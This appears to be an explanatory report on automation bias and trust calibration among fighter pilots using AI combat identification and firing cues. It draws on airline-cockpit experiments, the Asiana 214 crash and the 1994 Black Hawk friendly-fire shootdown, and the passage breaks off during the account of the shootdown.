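# Automation bias and trust calibration toward AI tactical recommendations in air combat

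## AI advice in the fighter cockpit and the ways a pilot can misuse it

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Trust calibration is matching one's trust in an aid to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Researchers have studied both for decades in settings such as airline cockpits and control rooms. Both now matter to fighter pilots because, since 2025, a few fighters have flown with machine-learning software that identifies a contact or cues the pilot to shoot at it. An AI recommendation is any output a learned model gives the pilot about what a contact is, how dangerous it is, or what to do about it.

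The pilot has seconds to weigh an AI recommendation about another aircraft, and usually cannot see that aircraft. A pilot who follows a wrong recommendation can kill an ally, as pilots did without AI over Iraq in 1994, and one who rejects a correct recommendation can be killed. Because either error can be fatal, telling pilots to trust the AI less is no better as a general rule than telling them to trust it more.

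### One engagement beyond visual range

In beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, the pilot cannot see the target and depends on sensors. Air forces keep their real timelines secret, and these vary with altitude, radar and missile, but simple arithmetic gives the scale. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 300 metres per second each, about the speed of sound at high altitude, so the gap between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. If one pilot detects the other at 120 kilometres and fires at 60, 100 seconds pass between detection and shot. A missile that averages 900 metres per second takes another 50 seconds to reach a target still flying towards it. Any division of those 150 seconds among the steps of an engagement is also a rough guess, but the order of the steps is standard.

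Detection comes first and might take 10 or 20 seconds. The fighter may find the contact with its own radar, an infrared sensor, or antennas that pick up the other aircraft's radar. Often a large early-warning aircraft flying well behind the fighters has detected the contact sooner and sends it over Link 16, the data link that allied aircraft, ships and ground units use to share positions and identities. The pilot then has a symbol with a position, height and speed. An AI can help by merging several sensors' tracks into one or by picking out the contact that deserves attention.

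The pilot then has to decide whether the contact is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, a step called combat identification. The pilot usually starts with an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with its own code. A missing answer doesn't prove that the contact is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, been switched off or been loaded with the wrong code. The pilot therefore also checks where Link 16 shows the known friendly aircraft, what type of radar the contact is using, where it came from and how it is flying. In the example, the pilot has perhaps 30 to 60 seconds for this step and spends part of that time flying, talking on the radio and watching other contacts. An AI identification arrives during this step.

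The pilot next checks the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a pilot may fire. They may require positive evidence of an enemy type besides the missing IFF reply, or a declaration from a controller. The check takes a few seconds if the conditions are plainly met and much longer if the pilot has to ask. A model can take these rules as an input and recommend accordingly.

If a pilot fires too early, the missile arrives slow and the target can outrun it, but waiting too long gives the opponent the first shot. The window for a good shot may last 10 or 20 seconds, and an AI can cue the pilot when it opens. After launch, the pilot normally keeps tracking the target so that the missile receives updates until its own seeker takes over. Meanwhile, the pilot has a few seconds at most to judge when to turn away from any missile the opponent has fired, and an AI can recommend the turn or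 fly it.

An early mistake affects the later steps in this sequence. Once the pilot has accepted "hostile", the rules check, the shot and the evasion all depend on that identification, and time to recheck it is running out. Most of the opportunity to catch a wrong identification comes in that half-minute or minute before the shot.

### The systems that have flown

Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the F-35, announced on 23 February that it had flown an AI identification model in the jet at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, under the name Project Overwatch. The company said this was the first time a tactical AI model had generated an independent combat identification on the pilot's display in flight. The model resolved ambiguities among "emitters", which *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (The Aviationist, 2026) explains are sources of radio-frequency signals,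 such as radars, communication systems and air defences. According to the article, the tool may be aimed at threats missing from the jet's existing database. The demonstration may therefore have concerned ground radars more than enemy fighters, though a fighter's radar is also an emitter. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* describes a company-led event that fed confusing inputs to the F-35's sensor fusion, the software that combines data from its sensors into one picture.

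After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label the new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next sortie. Such quick updates are an advantage against an enemy who changes radar signals, but they also mean that a pilot may fly in the afternoon with a different model from the one whose behavior they learned that morning.

A pilot would most want to know what "independent" means here. A second opinion adds evidence only to the extent that it uses different data or makes different errors. If the AI model uses the same antennas as the ordinary fusion software, one odd signal can cause errors in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lockheed Martin has not explained which data the model shares with the rest of the jet.

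Centaur, an AI agent built by the German defence company Helsing, goes further into the engagement. Helsing trains it by reinforcement learning, letting it fight simulated battles and rewarding what works. The Swedish manufacturer Saab (2025) put it into a Gripen E fighter, gave it control of the aircraft in beyond-visual-range (BVR) scenarios, and reported that it flew complex manoeuvres and "cued the pilot to fire". The three flights took place between 28 May and 3 June 2025. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that on the last flight the opponent was a crewed Gripen D, the weapons were simulated, and an early-warning aircraft supported each side with targeting data. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and in some runs they cut off the command-and-control data to see how the agent performed without it.

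*AI on wings*, a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programs (Nilsson, 2025), lists Centaur's inputs as the jet's own sensor data, the fused picture from outside, the mission plan, the rules of engagement and tasks from commanders. Its outputs are navigation and manoeuvre, target engagement, and communication with other aircraft. Helsing delivered a new version every week, each after three or four days of training, equivalent to about 30 years of virtual flying. Saab's stated aim is to reduce the pilot's workload (Jennings, *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*). Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the pilot remains the commander of the aircraft and gains "free brain power" for other things.

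Nilsson's slides give one result for the agent, "50/50…in May", under the question of who won. They do not give the number of engagements. The flight against the crewed Gripen D took place on 3 June, so it is unclear whether the figure covers flights, simulator duels or both. Even a firm figure would measure only how well the agent fights, and not how often its cue to fire was wrong or what the pilot did when it was.

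Nordic Defence Sector reported that a safety pilot aboard the AI-controlled aircraft stood ready to take over. The Gripen E has a single seat, so the pilot receiving the firing cues also had the job of watching the agent for faults. A squadron pilot with three other contacts to manage will not watch the agent that way, which is another reason for care in treating these flights as evidence about pilots.

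Saab has since disclosed its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reported on 3 November that the company had been testing them aboard the Gripen E for around two years, on tasks that included area assessment and denial, and battle damage assessment. Nilsson told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the timing depended only on how fast the Swedish procurement agency and air force could absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". Saab is still developing Centaur with Helsing, in which it holds a 5 percent stake. A week later, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* relayed Saab's account of trials in which one of its own agents controlled the Gripen E in BVR combat scenarios. The same family of agents can support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside.

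American flight tests have leaned towards AI for uncrewed aircraft. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, reported in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 with a human "on the loop", supervising and able to step in. In August, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) described 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights of an experimental F-16 using infrared sensor data. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range and DARPA was turning to beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat. These programmes show what the software can fly, but they bear only indirectly on how pilots use recommendations, because supervising an autonomous jet is a different job from receiving advice and having to act on it personally.

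None of the three companies has published an error rate for identifications or firing cues. They also haven't published how often pilots followed or rejected the advice, how long they took, or whether anyone tested them with deliberately wrong recommendations. Lockheed Martin claims a reduction in "pilot decision making latency" but gives no figure, and faster decisions are an improvement only if they are correct at least as often. It is also unknown whether the F-35's display showed how confident the model was. Secrecy explains some of these gaps. Public evidence on how pilots handle such advice therefore has to come from studies of older automation and of other people.

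### One contact, several kinds of error

Suppose a pilot on patrol picks up an inbound contact at 90 kilometres, and the AI labels it "hostile". The contact is actually a friendly fighter returning home with a dead transponder, so it doesn't reply to the IFF query. But the Link 16 display shows a friendly symbol, last updated 20 seconds ago, a few kilometres from the contact.

A pilot shows automation bias by accepting the model's label without looking at the Link 16 symbol, or by seeing the symbol and giving it no weight. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines the term more loosely, as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and describes two forms the resulting mistakes usually take. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice although other evidence contradicts it, as the pilot would by firing on the friendly aircraft. An omission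 error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Here, the pilot might not notice a second aircraft 20 kilometres behind because the model failed to flag it.

Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, and it builds up before the engagement starts. For example, a pilot may stop opening the sensor page to check the AI's label after it has been right on the last 40 contacts. Checking too rarely is complacency even on a day when nothing goes wrong. But a pilot who only occasionally checks a nearly perfect aid may be dividing scarce attention sensibly.

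Expectation bias is the tendency to read unclear evidence as what one already expected to see, and it can occur without automation. If the morning briefing warned of enemy fighters from this direction, the pilot may take a silent transponder and an inbound course as proof of an attack, with or without an AI label. Imagining the same contact with the label hidden helps separate expectation bias from automation bias. If the pilot would still have fired, expectation led to the shot; if the pilot would have held fire, the label did. Experimenters can run that comparison, but accident investigators can't, and in real cases the briefing and the AI often support the same conclusion.

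A pilot's reliance on the AI also does not always match their trust in it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still build on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the pilot uses the output. The review places the two in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and factors such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time can intervene at each link. A pilot might have little trust in the AI and still fire on its label because only four seconds remained and there was no other information. Another might trust the AI but be too busy to consult it. A questionnaire about trust after landing would therefore give the wrong idea of whether either pilot had relied on the AI.

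Disuse is ignoring or switching off an aid that would have improved the result. If the model wrongly marked three airliners as hostile last week, the pilot may have hidden its labels and will then miss a correct warning about the next real enemy.

Kahn and colleagues attribute automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. They add that time constraints, workload and stress can worsen or reduce the bias, but their brief leaves out these factors, which are a large part of the problem for a fighter pilot.

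### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and the pilot can follow it or reject it. With an AI label of "hostile", the four combinations look like this:

| | Pilot follows the label | Pilot rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | Appropriate reliance: the pilot fires on an enemy | Disuse: the enemy may get the first shot |
| **Label is wrong** | Commission error, if other evidence contradicted the label: the pilot fires on a friendly or neutral aircraft | Appropriate rejection: the pilot holds fire |

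The risks are reversed when the AI labels an aircraft "friendly" rather than "hostile". Accepting a wrong "friendly" label exposes the pilot to an enemy, while rejecting a correct one may lead the pilot to shoot an ally.

A pilot who often agrees with an AI is not necessarily showing automation bias, because the AI's advice may be good. Suppose an AI labels 100 contacts as hostile or friendly and gets 95 right, while the pilot working alone would get 80 right. A pilot who accepts every label makes 5 mistakes instead of 20. If the pilot reverses 20 labels at random to avoid deferring too much to the AI, on average 19 of those labels were right and one was wrong. The reversals add 19 mistakes and correct one, which brings the total to 23, more than the pilot would make without the AI.

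It would help if pilots rejected the few labels that other evidence contradicts. A pilot who relies on the aid because of its known track record is still weighing evidence. A pilot with automation bias follows the label without weighing it, and would have followed it just as readily if a friendly Link 16 symbol had been on top of the contact. The fault can't be seen when the advice is right, because careful and careless pilots both fire on the enemy, so an experiment has to include wrong advice and report separately how often pilots follow it. Following a wrong label isn't always bias, though. If nothing available to the pilot contradicted the label, the pilot made a reasonable decision on bad information.

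### Automating information and automating decisions

An identification label and a cue to fire are different kinds of help. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the human operator's performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

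On this scheme, Project Overwatch automates the analysis of information. Centaur's cue to fire automates the selection of a decision, at a level where the human still has to act on it, and Centaur's manoeuvring automates action almost completely. A pilot can check an identification against the IFF result, the Link 16 picture and the contact's behaviour, which all bear on the same question. A cue to fire is harder to check because it combines several judgments: that the target is hostile, that the rules permit a shot, that the missile will reach, and that waiting would be worse. If the cue comes too early, the pilot cannot tell from the cue alone which judgment was wrong. In the Centaur flights the agent had also flown the jet into position, so the pilot was judging a shot that the agent had set up.

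The boundary is less firm in combat than in the scheme. Where the rules allow a pilot to fire on any aircraft identified as hostile, the word "hostile" on the display is nearly a decision to fire. A label such as "radar type X, used by the following aircraft" leaves more of the judgment to the pilot, who then has more chance to notice a mistake.

### What it takes for trust to be calibrated

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, meaning reliance on automation when one should not rely on it. Trust that falls short of the capability is distrust, which leads to disuse. But a pilot whose trust is right on average can still go wrong on a particular contact, and Lee and See describe two further properties that address this problem.

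Resolution is how finely a pilot's trust distinguishes between levels of AI capability. If the AI is right 95% of the time on radars it trained on and 60% of the time on a new one, a pilot whose trust drops only from "very high" to "high" for the new radar has poor resolution.

Specificity has a functional and a temporal side. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust the agent's timing of a shot but doubt its identifications, while a less discriminating pilot trusts or distrusts the agent as a whole. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in the aid's capability from moment to moment. In the Centaur tests, for example, trust should have risen or fallen with the agent's performance when the testers cut the command-and-control data. Overwatch's retraining between sorties makes this harder because it may remove old errors and introduce new ones, and the pilot's own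 experience doesn't show which errors have changed.

In Lee and See's account, a pilot can base trust on three kinds of information: performance, meaning the aid's record; process, meaning how it works and whether its method suits the situation; and purpose, meaning what its designers built it for. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these and can be volatile when it rests on only one. Pilots can learn little about the process of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because its tactics come from millions of simulated hours rather than rules written by an engineer. Its purpose is easy to state in a briefing, but trust still has to rest mostly on performance, which weekly or overnight updates keep changing. Pilots' trust in such agents would probably swing sharply after a visible mistake, though nobody has published data from these aircraft to test this.

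Selecting pilots with a sceptical temperament would not obviously help. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Experience also affects trust and reliance. In a 1996 study by Riley, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

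## Automation errors in airline cockpits

Airliners had computers that diagnose faults and recommend actions decades before any fighter had AI that identifies contacts, so much of what researchers know about automation bias comes from simulated airline flying. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the best-known experiments in the 1990s, some with airline pilots and some with students. Later papers sometimes mix the two groups' figures. The exact error rates below come from students.

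### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a computer screen, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that displayed a message announcing each event and recommending a response.

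Skitka built 12 failures into the aid. It gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. She told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

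Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it raised the average score from 71.85 to 83.03, or about 0.13 per event. On the 12 where it failed, the scores imply that correct responses fell from nearly 12 to fewer than 6, or about 0.52 per event. If the students' behavior had stayed the same, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out once the aid failed on about one event in five. That estimate counts every mistake equally, but shooting down an ally is a mistake that many correct labels can't offset, so a combat aid would have to fail much less often to be worth using.

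The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it when the gauges contradicted it, so their reliance did not come from believing it was nearly perfect. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid did not free much attention either. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, and rated the work as equally difficult. Saab hopes its agent will give pilots "free brain power", but that needs to be tested separately, because supervising an aid may leave a pilot with little attention to spare.

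### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, where computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials by the same research group in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the crew alerting display. They then made the display show a false fire warning.

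Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' choice is partly defensible. A 747 flies safely on three engines, while a real fire can destroy it, so shutting down a healthy engine is a fairly minor mistake. A pilot could not justify firing a missile at a friendly aircraft in this way, and might check more carefully for that reason. But the pilots in the simulator did not defend their choice this way when asked. Aviation Today also cites a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

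When pilots described to Mosier and colleagues how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to remember cues that they had expected but the simulator had never shown. After a mistaken shot, a fighter pilot may sincerely report seeing indications of a missing IFF reply and a hostile radar signal when the display showed only the AI's label. Investigators would therefore need a recording of the display, and experimenters would need to track where pilots looked instead of asking them.

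Later laboratory experiments suggest three ways people come to follow an automated aid when it is wrong. They may not check all the other information, they may check it but discount it, or they may look at it without taking it in. Placing a friendly Link 16 symbol beside a "hostile" label would mainly help with the first.

### Second crew members, instructions and accountability

Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation errors with 144 more students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. The experimenters also gave the second student in each pair 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties, so that student was not free to watch the instruments. The result therefore applies more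 to a busy partner than to one whose only job is to check.

Skitka's group ran a companion study with professional airline crews and found automation bias there too. That study included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether having a second pilot reduced the errors. The evidence that crew size makes no difference comes from the study of students.

The student experiment also compared three sets of instructions. Students told that they *could* check the aid made 3.84 commission errors on average, and those told that they *must* check it made 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third group, which also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it produces, made 2.59, still following more than two in five of the wrong recommendations. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the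 experiment in 2000, concluded that teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, since a recommendation gives the user something to check, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event.

Holding people accountable had different effects on students and pilots. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000, cited in a thesis by Wilkins), the same three researchers found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In the 1998 study of airline pilots, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

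That last finding is a correlation, and careful pilots may be the ones who both check and feel responsible. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, so an experimenter could do little to strengthen that feeling. The same would go for fighter pilots, who answer for every weapon they release. Reminding them of this probably would not produce the improvement seen in students.

### How steady reliability leads to complacency

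The students in Skitka's experiments missed events that the aid did not report. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, studied how an aid's track record affects such misses. Their participants, who were not pilots, tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system was meant to detect and correct engine faults. When it failed, the participants had to step in.

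For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for those whose automation had constant reliability.

In a second experiment, participants had only the automation to monitor, and they caught nearly all its failures even when its reliability was constant. When they had other work to do, they gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, and a system that had behaved the same way for half an hour no longer seemed to need monitoring.

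This result probably matters more in combat than in a quiet airliner cruise, because a fighter pilot always has other work to do. It also means that pilots may monitor an AI less well if it performs steadily in training than if its performance visibly changes. Instructors can insert failures into practice sessions to keep pilots alert. Frequently retraining the model might also help, but only if pilots notice that its performance has changed.

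### Mode confusion

A pilot can also make a mistake when the automation is working as designed but not doing what the pilot thinks it is doing. Automated flight systems have modes, settings that determine what the system controls and what it aims for. The same lever movement can have different effects in different modes.

Mode confusion, which has persisted through several generations of airliners, develops in three steps. First, the system changes mode, sometimes as a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. The pilot then misses the change, often because the only sign is a few letters on a display. Finally, the pilot makes an input that would have been right in the old mode, or relies on the automation for a task it no longer performs, and the aircraft behaves unexpectedly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots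 understood and kept track of their flight management systems.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, in good weather and with nothing wrong with the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) summarizes it in detail.

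The captain flying was a trainee on the 777, with 9,684 flight hours but only 33.5 in training flights on that aircraft. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer sat behind them. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the trainee had never flown a visual approach without that beam outside a simulator and was "stressed" about it.

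The aircraft was too high before any mode confusion began. A controller had asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the airport. When the trainee selected that speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the descent rate fell to 300 feet per minute. At the start of the final approach, 5.4 nautical miles out, the aircraft was still 450 feet above the published height. The trainee then set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height the crew would climb to if they abandoned the landing.

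To descend faster, the pilot chose a mode called "flight level change", in which the aircraft flies towards the selected altitude. That altitude was now above the aircraft, so the nose came up and the engines added thrust. The airline's procedures required him to announce the new mode, but he did not, and the instructor was probably busy setting the flaps.

The trainee reacted by disconnecting the autopilot, pulling the thrust levers back to idle and pushing the nose down. Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called "hold". In that mode it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, a message on the display marked the change for 10 seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed the change. The trainee told investigators he had believed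 the autothrottle was "always working".

The crew came close to undoing the error by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors, the displays that show steering guidance, and then switching one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, turning both off would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. But the crew never had both off at the same time.

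At 500 feet, the aircraft was only slightly high and at its target speed of 137 knots, but it was still slowing. The engines were at idle, and it was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The idle engines and descent rate alone should have led the crew to abandon the landing. They continued, as crews across the industry do in about 97% of unstable approaches, according to Lacagnina.

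At around 200 feet, four red lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was much too low. The instructor said "It's low", and the trainee raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The low-speed warning came at 120 knots. The instructor added power a few seconds later, but the engines could not respond in time. The crash killed three of the 291 passengers and seriously injured 49 people.

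An investigator quoted in ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash* said that a working autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident. The trainee's mistaken belief was therefore a major cause, but not the only one. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation. The board also faulted Boeing's documentation and the airline's training for poorly explaining a complicated system, and other Asiana pilots and instructors shared the trainee's misunderstanding.

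The low-speed alert was a separate design failure. Its designers meant it to prevent stalls in cruise, where a pilot has thousands of feet to recover. The NTSB suggested that an alert for landing might need to account for height and engine response time. A combat aid that tests well at long range and high altitude could have the same weakness in a close, fast engagement.

Experience corrects such misunderstandings slowly. The investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the line for about three months. Pilots flying with an agent that changes as often as Centaur did would never get three months' experience with one version.

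### How far the airline evidence applies to combat

Airline crews usually have more time than fighter pilots, though the Asiana crew did not have much. At the descent rates in the official account, the aircraft took about a minute to come down from 1,300 feet, and the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed before it reached that height. A fighter pilot might have a similar amount of time, half a minute to a minute, to identify a contact. The pilots who received the false fire warning acted on one message although five other indicators were available, so people evidently make commission errors even without combat's time pressure. With less time, pilots would probably check less often, but these experiments cannot be used to estimate how much less.

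The 65% error rate should not be applied to fighter pilots, because Skitka's students had gauges they knew were completely reliable. A fighter pilot may have to weigh the AI's label against a silent transponder and a Link 16 position that is 20 seconds old. When the other evidence is also doubtful, following the label is more defensible, but the pilot will find it harder to recognise when the label is wrong.

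Most fighter pilots are alone in the cockpit. The student results suggest that flying alone removes little protection against automation bias, but the Asiana flight gives some reason to doubt this. The relief first officer called out "sink rate" three times, and the pilots did slow the descent, though late. A wingman or a controller might give a fighter pilot similar warnings. They would be poor checks on the AI, however, if their displays showed the same model's label. The airline experiments did not test that arrangement.

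In the simulator, pilots who could state the rule for confirming a fire still broke it, so knowing the procedure gave them little protection. Rules of engagement may work better if the weapon stays locked until the pilot obtains a second piece of evidence than if the pilot merely knows that it is required. This is a guess based on the fire-warning result, and the airline studies did not test it.

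Parasuraman's complacency result applies best to patrols and weeks of training sorties, when a fighter pilot, like the study's participants, watches the automation for long periods while doing other things. A 150-second engagement is too short for complacency to develop, but the pilot enters it with whatever habit has already formed.

Mode confusion probably carries over most directly to air combat, because it can occur without an enemy or a faulty model. Suppose an agent is steering a fighter and keeping its radar on a target. The pilot moves the stick to avoid a wingman, and the software returns control of both the steering and the radar. If the pilot notices only the change in steering, a missile already in flight may stop receiving updates. An AI that only identifies contacts could cause a similar surprise if it lost a data source but kept displaying labels in the same form.

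The largest gap in the airline evidence is that it does not cover deception. Experimenters scheduled the failures in the airline studies, and the Asiana automation worked as designed. An enemy can look for signals that a model misclassifies and save them for when a mistake would help the enemy most. Forty correct labels on patrol would then be weak evidence that the next one is correct. The airline evidence cannot show whether pilots would become suspicious in time, or whether knowing about possible deception would also make them reject good advice.

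## Pilots who shot down friendly aircraft: Iraq 1994 and the Gulf 2026

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Unlike the pilots in the airline studies, they had to decide whether to fire a weapon. They had no AI to advise them and relied on radar, an IFF interrogator, a radio link to an early-warning aircraft and their own eyes. Their mistake is a useful comparison for any future shootdown involving AI because it shows how badly pilots can misidentify an aircraft without it.

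Much of what follows comes from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, which reviewed the Air Force's investigation and interviewed more than 160 people.

### What the pilots knew before the flight

The F-15s were enforcing a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up north of the 36th parallel to protect Iraqi Kurds. That morning the two pilots had to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft before the day's other coalition flights arrived. Under written orders, no friendly aircraft was to enter before them. But commanders had made an exception for the Black Hawks, which often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exception, according to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

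The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters only "as required", with no times. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, adds that the summary sheet the pilots carried on their knees omitted even this entry. An F-16 squadron in the same operation had the helicopters' schedule because its commander had made a special effort to get it. Shortly before entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the commanders' representative aboard the early-warning aircraft and heard that nothing had changed.

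This information gave the pilots good reason to expect no friendly helicopters, but the history of the zone was a reason to expect them. Black Hawks flew to Zakhu on most days (Leveson, 2011, *Engineering a Safer World*), while coalition fighters had shot down only one Iraqi aircraft in three years. A pilot who knew both facts would have been much readier to assume that a slow helicopter was American, although this flight was going deeper into Iraq than usual.

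### Eight minutes from radar contact to missile

At 7:22 the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow contact 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) away. The pilots fired at about 7:30, so they had around eight minutes, compared with 150 seconds in the head-on engagement described earlier.

The lead pilot began by querying two IFF modes. Mode I uses a general code that all friendly aircraft in an area share. Mode IV is encrypted, so a correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. He got no reply in Mode I. In Mode IV, his display showed a friendly reply for about a second, then none for the next four or five. He tried both modes again and got no reply. On the day of the shootdown, he reported that the first Mode IV query had been positive. Nine days later, he told investigators that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the equipment.

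The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the missing Mode I reply on the helicopter crews, who were still using the code for flights in Turkey instead of the code for Iraq. GAO found this explanation mistaken. The lead pilot had described four attempts to query the helicopters. An Air Force task force determined that his display should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code, on the settings he described for two of those attempts. The early-warning aircraft was receiving friendly replies in both modes at the time. Eflein's study repeats the wrong-code explanation.

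Nobody has explained the Mode IV failure either. Investigators found nothing wrong with the lead pilot's interrogator, but the wingman's could not display Mode IV signals from their test equipment. The shootdown destroyed one helicopter's transponder and damaged the other's too badly for them to tell whether it had been fully working.

The early-warning aircraft was an AWACS, a converted airliner with a large radar on top and controllers inside. Its crew knew the Black Hawks had left Zakhu. The helicopter pilots had given their destination by its code name, "Lima", but the controller handling them didn't look it up and assumed they would stay near the edge of the zone. When mountains blocked the helicopters' signals, the "H" that marked them disappeared from the senior director's screen. A surveillance officer put an arrow on that screen to point out the spot, but the senior director did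 not respond, and the system removed the arrow after 60 seconds. A minute after the F-15s entered the zone, a controller deleted the last symbol for the helicopters.

The lead pilot reported his contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller answered "clean there", meaning he had no radar contact at that position. About a minute later, the AWACS began to receive friendly IFF replies from the helicopters, at first intermittently. When the lead pilot called again, he heard only "hits there", which meant a radar return. Eflein points out that the phrase for a friendly IFF reply would have been "paints there". The helicopters' IFF replies became continuous about four minutes before the shootdown and remained so for two minutes, until the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens to tell apart. During this time, nobody on the AWACS told the pilots that the contact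 might be friendly.

It was the crew's first day working together. Leveson and colleagues report that two experienced staff members were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping.

The lead pilot could not tell whether the controller had looked for friendly replies and found none, or had not looked at all. A pilot could have the same difficulty when an AI displays no warning, unless the display shows whether the system completed the check or could not make it.

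### A look of three or four seconds

The rules now called for a visual identification. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, roughly 1,000 feet to the left of the leading helicopter and 500 feet above it. He told GAO that he looked for "between 3 and 4 seconds". The wingman passed about 2,000 feet from the other helicopter and looked for two or three seconds.

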